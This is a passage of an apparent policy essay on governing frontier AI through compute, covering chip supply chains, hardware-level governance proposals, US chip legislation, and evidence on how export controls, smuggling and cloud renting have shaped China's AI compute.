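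The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for this. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Amodei also notes that the White House Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had adopted earlier the same month. But there were other pressures in both cases. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments had persuaded 16 companies to promise safety frameworks, and the accord followed a summer of alarming incidents.

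Amodei admits that a lab has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because the company draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He points to Amodei's statement that the method still works to some extent from second place. If so, a lab that wants to spread good habits has less reason to stay in front.

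The mechanism is probably weaker between American and Chinese labs, because few engineers choose between Anthropic and Moonshot as they might between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Chinese organisations have adopted some of the same language. Zhipu AI, a Beijing lab, was one of the 16 companies at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association, and in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. Yet none of the twelve companies on METR's list was Chinese. This suggests that ideas about safety do spread between the two countries, but that signing a general commitment is much easier than delaying a model or letting outsiders inspect the lab.

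American rules offer no direct remedy against labs that do not copy good practice. SB 53 makes no general exception for foreign companies, but its fines would deter a Chinese open-weight lab no better than Europe's would. Even as a moral commitment, the accord binds only its six signatories. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. The most important is restricting China's access to chips.

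## Why chips give a few countries worldwide leverage

Every developer of frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make most of those chips and the best machines for producing them. The governments of these countries can therefore largely decide who can train a frontier model, whether or not the buyers' governments agree. This leverage is the strongest argument for local control, because it doesn't rely on rivals' goodwill.

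### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a chip designer in California, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). That figure excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but those companies are also American, so competition from them does little to weaken the position of the United States.

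A factory then prints the design onto silicon in many layers, using lithography machines. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Factories may be able to make high-end chips with older machines, but much less efficiently. Taiwan's TSMC runs the leading factories.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. A data centre connects thousands of these units, and a developer owns them or rents time on them.

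| Step | Leading companies | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs (2023) |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All EUV machines on sale |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all between them |
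| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most of Nvidia's top AI chips |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | Most of those outside China that can train large models (2024) |

Some of these shares are several years old and will have changed, but they matter less than how the steps depend on each other. A chipmaker needs every step, so a government that fully controls one can hold up production without other governments' help. If several countries share a step, all of them have to refuse to supply it. For example, the United States could not cut anyone off from high-bandwidth memory by restraining Micron alone, because they would buy it from South Korea instead.

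Withholding chips takes effect sooner than withholding the machines that make them. A country that can't buy new chips stops adding to its computing power almost at once, though the chips it already has will run for years. A country that can't buy lithography machines may not notice for some time, until it can't build the next generation of factories. In both cases, suppliers have much more control over how fast a country's compute grows than over how much it already has.

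### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues were not the first to notice that compute might be a good thing to regulate, and they credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as an early example. But they gave the idea its usual form. They argue that compute has four properties that make it governable:

- *Detectable:* training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a great deal of power.
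- *Excludable:* a chip is a physical object, so a seller can refuse to hand it over.
- *Quantifiable:* people can count chips and measure how many operations they perform.
- *Made by a concentrated industry:* a few companies dominate the most difficult steps.

They rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
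| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the contrast with algorithms is hard to dispute. A researcher can carry a better training method across a border in their head. A thousand labs can then use that method at once, while only one lab can have a particular chip.

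Each property has limits. Most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so a satellite image of a big building with a power line doesn't show that anyone is training AI there, and a determined government could build underground. Counting operations measures the size of a training run rather than how dangerous the model will be. Controlling compute is also a much better way to regulate training than use. A single copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips than its training did, so a regulator watching for large clusters could easily miss someone running stolen weights.

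### What regulators could do with it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published by the computer scientist Samar Ansari in April 2026, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four groups by how close they are to working: those ready to deploy, "near-term" ones that need engineering but no fundamental research, plausible ones with no working prototype, and speculative ones. Governments could build up their controls roughly in the order below, and each step is less ready than most of those before it.

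| Tool | Readiness (Ansari) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | Ready | Developers supply the figures |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Smugglers don't update it |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | A disconnected chip doesn't answer |
| On-chip meters, licences and off-switches | No working prototype | The owner can attack the chip |
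| On-chip networking limits; approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nobody has built either |

**Reporting.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to tell the government about frontier training runs, safety test results, and any computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it had shown that such reporting is administratively possible. The EU still applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ansari points out that these rules rely on companies' own figures, which no government has an independent technical way to check.

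Cloud providers could supply some of the missing evidence, since they already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. In tests on cooperative systems, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has shown that the software would work on a customer trying to disguise the job. Power readings can also reveal a large cluster, but they can't show whether it is training AI or running something else, such as a climate simulation.

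Banks must find out who their customers are, and cloud providers could face the same duty. They would verify who owns any company that rents a lot of compute and check its stated purpose. A provider could keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise an alarm when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. But no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere. Researchers at RAND calculated that someone could divide the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Providers would have to share information to catch this.

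A registry would give every advanced chip an identifier and record each owner from manufacture to disposal, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. This is practical because few factories make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could produce the relevant generations. A registry shows who should have each chip, so it is useful mainly when someone checks whether they still do.

A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key, and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds came from at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the key and leaving it behind on another device. Ansari cites an estimate that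 a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

This method has advanced since Ansari's survey. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and signal delays to estimate where chips are (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States to use the software, but it gave no start date (Dylan Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

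Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in Voltgrid News's *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, though not to identify a building. The larger problem is a chip that stops responding, which could be in Shenzhen or awaiting repair in Kuala Lumpur. Unless a lost signal leads to an inspection, a halt to further sales or some other consequence, smugglers will simply disconnect the chips from the internet.

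The most ambitious proposals would build limits into the chip itself. A meter would count the chip's operations, and a licence would let it run for a set period or number of operations. The chip would then need a new licence signed by a regulator. In one scheme, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. In another, thousands of tiny off-switches each control an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand of them would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors.

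Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 counts its operations and has a secure area that can prove which software it is running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the owner may be able to tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. The secure area protects against other users of a shared machine, but not against an owner who physically tampers with the chip. Ansari also doubts that the tiny off-switches leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

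Security may not need to be perfect, because a company will usually give up if breaking the lock costs more than obeying the rule. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break into any individual chip, but doing so for tens of thousands would be extremely expensive. It would do better to corrupt the design or the factory, so that every chip was made with a flaw.

The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading companies started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI could speed up the design work, and new chips soon outnumber old ones because the world's stock of compute is growing quickly. But anyone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can't count on locks that don't exist yet, and would have to rely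 on export licences, customer checks, inspections and location software.

### Will American law require location checks?

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of detecting illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would let it choose the method. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, companies' own statements and location signals among the options.

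These are very different levels of protection. A statement by the company is only a promise, and the March text describes on-site audits as "periodic". The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting an audit can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

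In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's technical staff had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would track neoclouds' chips makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for software checks.

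On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bill and two related ones for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from last year's bill.

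### Few members, long reach

A coalition of supplier countries could attach conditions to every advanced chip it sells. It might supply only data centres that report large training runs, check their customers and accept location software. It could later add a limit on the size of training runs. A government that wanted the chips would have to accept these terms, although it had no part in writing them.

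The United States already does some of this. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. So if a Malaysian company rents chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer, it may need a US licence, even though the chips never enter the United States or China.

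The threshold is fairly low, at 12 million points on the scale that US export rules use to measure processing performance, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would have cost roughly $24 million in 2025. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale OpenAI first passed with GPT-4. Biden's reporting threshold for clusters in the United States was over a hundred times higher.

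Chip companies extend this reach. Nvidia now reportedly demands a list of a neocloud's customers before allocating chips, and it checks some sites in person after delivery. A government can inspect only a limited number of data centres abroad, but a supplier can require customers who depend on its chips to cooperate before it ships more.

This is still local control, but it can bind a company in Brazil as firmly as a treaty would, and more quickly. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, has described the American restrictions as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for chips. Someone who thinks limits on superintelligence must apply everywhere could accept such a coalition if it reached every country able to build superintelligence.

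The coalition can do so only while its members stay together, and their interests differ. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act, one of the bills attached to the defence bill, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. During negotiations, its sponsors replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. When one member sets a deadline for the others, the coalition rests partly on pressure as well as persuasion. That may be enough, since the partners also depend on the United States for technology and defence, but the pressure gives them a reason to reduce that dependence.

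An executive at a company that sells servers in Malaysia told the trade publication CRN that he supported the safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Ansari expects much stronger resistance to chips that Washington could switch off remotely, because no government wants a foreign power to be able to shut down computers its hospitals and banks depend on. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would make the system more acceptable, but it would also make the coalition more like an international institution.

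Pressing too hard could also encourage China to make its own chips faster. A game-theoretic study that Ansari cites finds that very strict controls can backfire in this way, while very loose ones are easy to evade. Estimates of how long China would need to replace foreign suppliers range from a few years to decades. If it takes decades, the coalition has time to develop better tools and can risk using its leverage now, but if it takes only a few years, the suppliers could lose their leverage before on-chip limits are in wide use.

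The coalition also does not by itself restrain the United States, where the leading labs are. Taiwan could refuse to make chips for American companies that ignored safety rules, but it is very unlikely to try because it relies on American protection. Only the US government can realistically use compute to slow American labs, and it has abolished the federal reporting system that would have helped. The chip supply therefore gives a few countries great power over places that are far from building superintelligence, and much less over the two countries that are closest to it. How much power it gives them over China depends on how well export controls have worked so far.

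## What chip export controls on China have achieved

American limits on selling AI chips to China are the main real-world test of local control through compute. The United States imposed them without China's consent and has had four years to make them work. China has far less compute than the United States, but its best models are only months behind.

### Four years of changing rules

The earliest American controls covered chipmaking equipment or particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted the chips themselves.

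| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits, which ends sales of two chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
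| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | It allows sales of the much stronger H200 to China under licence |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The 2022 limits applied to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in the year before the United States closed this loophole. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. That made it poor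 for training models but good for running them, and China bought about 1.5 million.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration dropped it before it took full effect. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also removed the export category for model weights.

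As of early December 2026, Chinese companies can buy H200s with an American licence, but not Nvidia's newest chips. Under a new rule, foreign data centres that already provide these companies with a lot of compute have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if the government confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China.

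### How much compute China has

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the compute, because its chips were weaker on average.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate that left out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate of about 14% included both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

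| Source of China's compute (ChinaTalk) | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies need for the work they do, and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare their work until they had finished, but the second admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

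About half of China's compute comes from smuggling and renting. Grunewald (2026) also estimates their combined share at almost half in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Without these two sources, the controls would have left China with roughly half as much compute.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed public study of chip smuggling to China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, not counting compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of the compute inside China.

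Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. On the supply end, the cases it collected from indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

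For the sales end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. It ran both calculations many times with different plausible inputs, in a Monte Carlo simulation. The median was about 530,000 from the supply end and about 700,000 from the sales end. The final estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

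The two results are reasonably close but not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate is also largely a guess. Epoch AI says it cannot tell from the evidence whether investigators and journalists find 10% of smuggling or 80%, and those rates would imply very different totals.

A single disputed case, that of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed is included because Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of its chips. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

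In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At that median, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

| Median estimate | CNAS | Epoch AI |
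|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | – | 480,000 |

The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 are fairly close, though Epoch AI based its count of sellers on CNAS's method. They differ more on computing power because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer chips.

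More recent evidence suggests the total may be higher. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such records rarely match exactly, and they include ordinary servers, but the gap is very large.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. In one alleged case, servers equal to about 141,000 H100s would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be up to about 2 million H100-equivalents, above Epoch AI's range. The 1.5-gigawatt figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026. It comes from SemiAnalysis, which offers the detailed data only to paying subscribers.

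Smuggling on this scale partly reflects how little the United States has spent on stopping it. CNAS calculated that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were probably more than twice the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's export agency. Political will has also been uneven. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and only put the company on its trade blacklist in November, after a public scandal. A more determined government could probably do much better, but anyone relying on local control has to plan for the government that will actually enforce it, including its close ties to the companies concerned.

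### Rented chips

Renting chips through the cloud has probably given China more compute than smuggling them, and renting was generally legal until November 2026. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's best chips, but it could use ones located in Malaysia over the internet as long as a non-Chinese company owned them. Parekh says the US government largely chose this system. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total compute by over 60%.

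ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use chips abroad for their largest training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This reason is not very convincing, because the chips in a Malaysian data centre are next to each other and the researchers in Beijing mainly need to send instructions and receive results. China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

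Rented chips are much easier to control than smuggled ones, because the provider knows who its customer is and can end the service, while the US government can't switch off a smuggled chip in China. If the November rule stopped all renting, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would fall by more than a third. Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

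### China's own chips

Chinese companies now have more than half of their home market for AI chips, although Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in those six months, 86% more than a year earlier (AdValorem, *1‑Quarter Shift*, 2026).

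Shares of the Chinese market are a poor measure of the balance between the two countries, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere and they are much more powerful. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much as the United States.

China's main bottleneck in making AI chips is high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) each year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company makes it in volume yet, though Huawei sells chips with own-brand memory whose manufacturer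 it does not name. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. This is partly because Nvidia's output is growing so fast that Huawei could make more chips every year and still fall further behind.

The difference is visible in individual data centres. Cottier estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

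### Why Chinese models are so close

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has about as much as the rival had two years earlier. If compute alone determined how good models are, China would be about two years behind, but most measurements put the gap at between four months and a year.

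There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- *Copying.* Distillation and published American research let Chinese labs reach the same level with less compute.
- *Efficiency.* Labs with few chips have a strong reason to find cheaper methods.
- *Concentration.* A training run uses only part of a country's chips, so China can compete if it gathers enough of them in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from another Washington think tank, argues that this matters more than national totals.
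- *Leaks and delays.* The early rules left large gaps, and China kept the chips it had already bought. CNAS found that by 2025 Chinese developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models for which the hardware was known.

If leaks are the main reason, better enforcement should widen the gap. If copying is the main reason, chip controls will achieve little unless American labs also protect their models. Supporters of the controls would find efficiency the most discouraging explanation, because the controls do not cover algorithms.

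Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on Nvidia chips and a crackdown on distillation could together widen the gap through 2027. If both take effect at once, it will be hard to tell which one widened it.

CSIS expects the controls to have more effect over time. China can assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips from several sources, but it would struggle to assemble millions if a frontier model needed them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a lack of compute is already holding Chinese labs back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much as the entire Chinese AI industry.

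The evidence that export controls have reduced China's compute is strong, but nobody has measured how many months this has added to the American lead. A lead of only a few months does not show that the controls have failed, because China might have caught up already without them.

### Do controls speed up a Chinese chip industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls encourage China to become self-sufficient, and that selling it American chips would keep it dependent. Huang has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, because foreign suppliers would lose their leverage over China if it made all its own chips.

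Export controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money to improve its hardware and gives engineers a reason to fix its software. Analysts expect Chinese chips to take over nearly the whole domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Outsiders have also underestimated China's manufacturers before. According to CSIS, the Chinese company SMIC used older machines in 2022 to make 7-nanometre chips, which experts had thought well beyond its ability.

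However, China seems determined to become self-sufficient in chips whatever the United States does, which makes it hard to keep the country dependent on American ones. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, China restricted imports of it. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States permitted their sale, fewer than the number Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed.

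The objection also applies much more to controls on chips than to controls on the memory and machines needed to make them. Withholding Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but if memory limits Huawei's production, the company already has more demand than it can meet. Withholding memory and machines directly limits how many chips it can make. Chinese chipmakers would probably benefit most from a ban on finished chips that still let them buy the equipment to make their own.

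Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under the looser one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through big American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, it enforces its limits on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
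|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If critics are completely right about self-sufficiency, China's chip production would grow quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones. On these figures, the ratio in 2030 would still be 5 under either policy, so strict controls would give the United States the same lead that year as loose ones, and a much larger lead in 2027.

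Export controls may give less leverage over China in the longer run. If the controls are strict and Chinese chip production grows fast, foreign suppliers would have little left to withhold after 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 might accept that, because the next two years matter most. But preventing superintelligence for decades would require China's cooperation by the time the leverage ran out.

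### Keeping China behind and preventing superintelligence

Export controls could keep China behind and still not prevent superintelligence, because they do not limit the United States, whose share of new compute has risen while they have been in force. They may speed up American development slightly, because if chipmakers can sell everything they produce, a chip that China cannot buy goes to another customer, most likely an American one.

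The controls also limit China's compute only relative to the American total, which keeps growing. On paper, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training, in under three hours, although nobody could connect all those chips for a single run. The world's compute doubles about every seven months, so even doubling the US lead over China from 6 times to 12 times equals only about seven months of growth.

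The controls can still help prevent superintelligence indirectly. They reduce the number of developers close to building it and give the United States more time to slow down without losing its lead.

This works only if the United States uses the extra time to improve safety. In the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts, export controls lower the follower's speed, *s*, but the leader still chooses its own speed, *f*. If American labs continue at full speed, the controls make the first superintelligence more likely to be American but don't make it safer. So far, the federal government's limits on China's access to chips are legally binding, but the safety commitments in its accord with American AI companies are voluntary.

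## How cheaper training weakens control through chips

A limit on chips or FLOP only indirectly restricts what AI can do, and it becomes less effective as developers learn to train more capable models with the same computing power. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which the training compute needed for a given capability falls. It includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

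*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. It gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and, at that rate, would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls nearly fourfold a year.

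### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. The number of years it takes to fall from *C* to *D* is

*t* = log(*C*/*D*) / log *r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will need 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). The last column of the table shows when sixteen H100s, a cluster that a well-funded university lab might own, could do the training within a year at 40% of their theoretical speed.

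| Annual fall | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A government would have to lower its threshold just as fast to keep the capability out of reach. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. After 4.2 years of threefold progress a year, a ban with the same effect would have to start at 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under ten months. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably have to give up on controlling AI through compute if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

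A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed for training much faster than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals 1.8 years of threefold yearly progress, so a similar discovery tomorrow would shorten the 4.2 years in the example to 2.4. The transformer's real effect may have been larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes a figure of 60 to the same study, and its own extrapolation gives about 77 for the training runs of 2017. Either figure equals almost four years of progress. Governments can plan for a steady decline in the compute needed, but they might get little warning of a sudden drop.

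### Whether threefold is right

Recent estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. Ho's estimate is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining.

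MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the least compute used to reach that score by each date. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and newer models may be tuned to the tests. The paper's final forecast is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from two to 200. A commenter who considered the method unreliable still predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one score.

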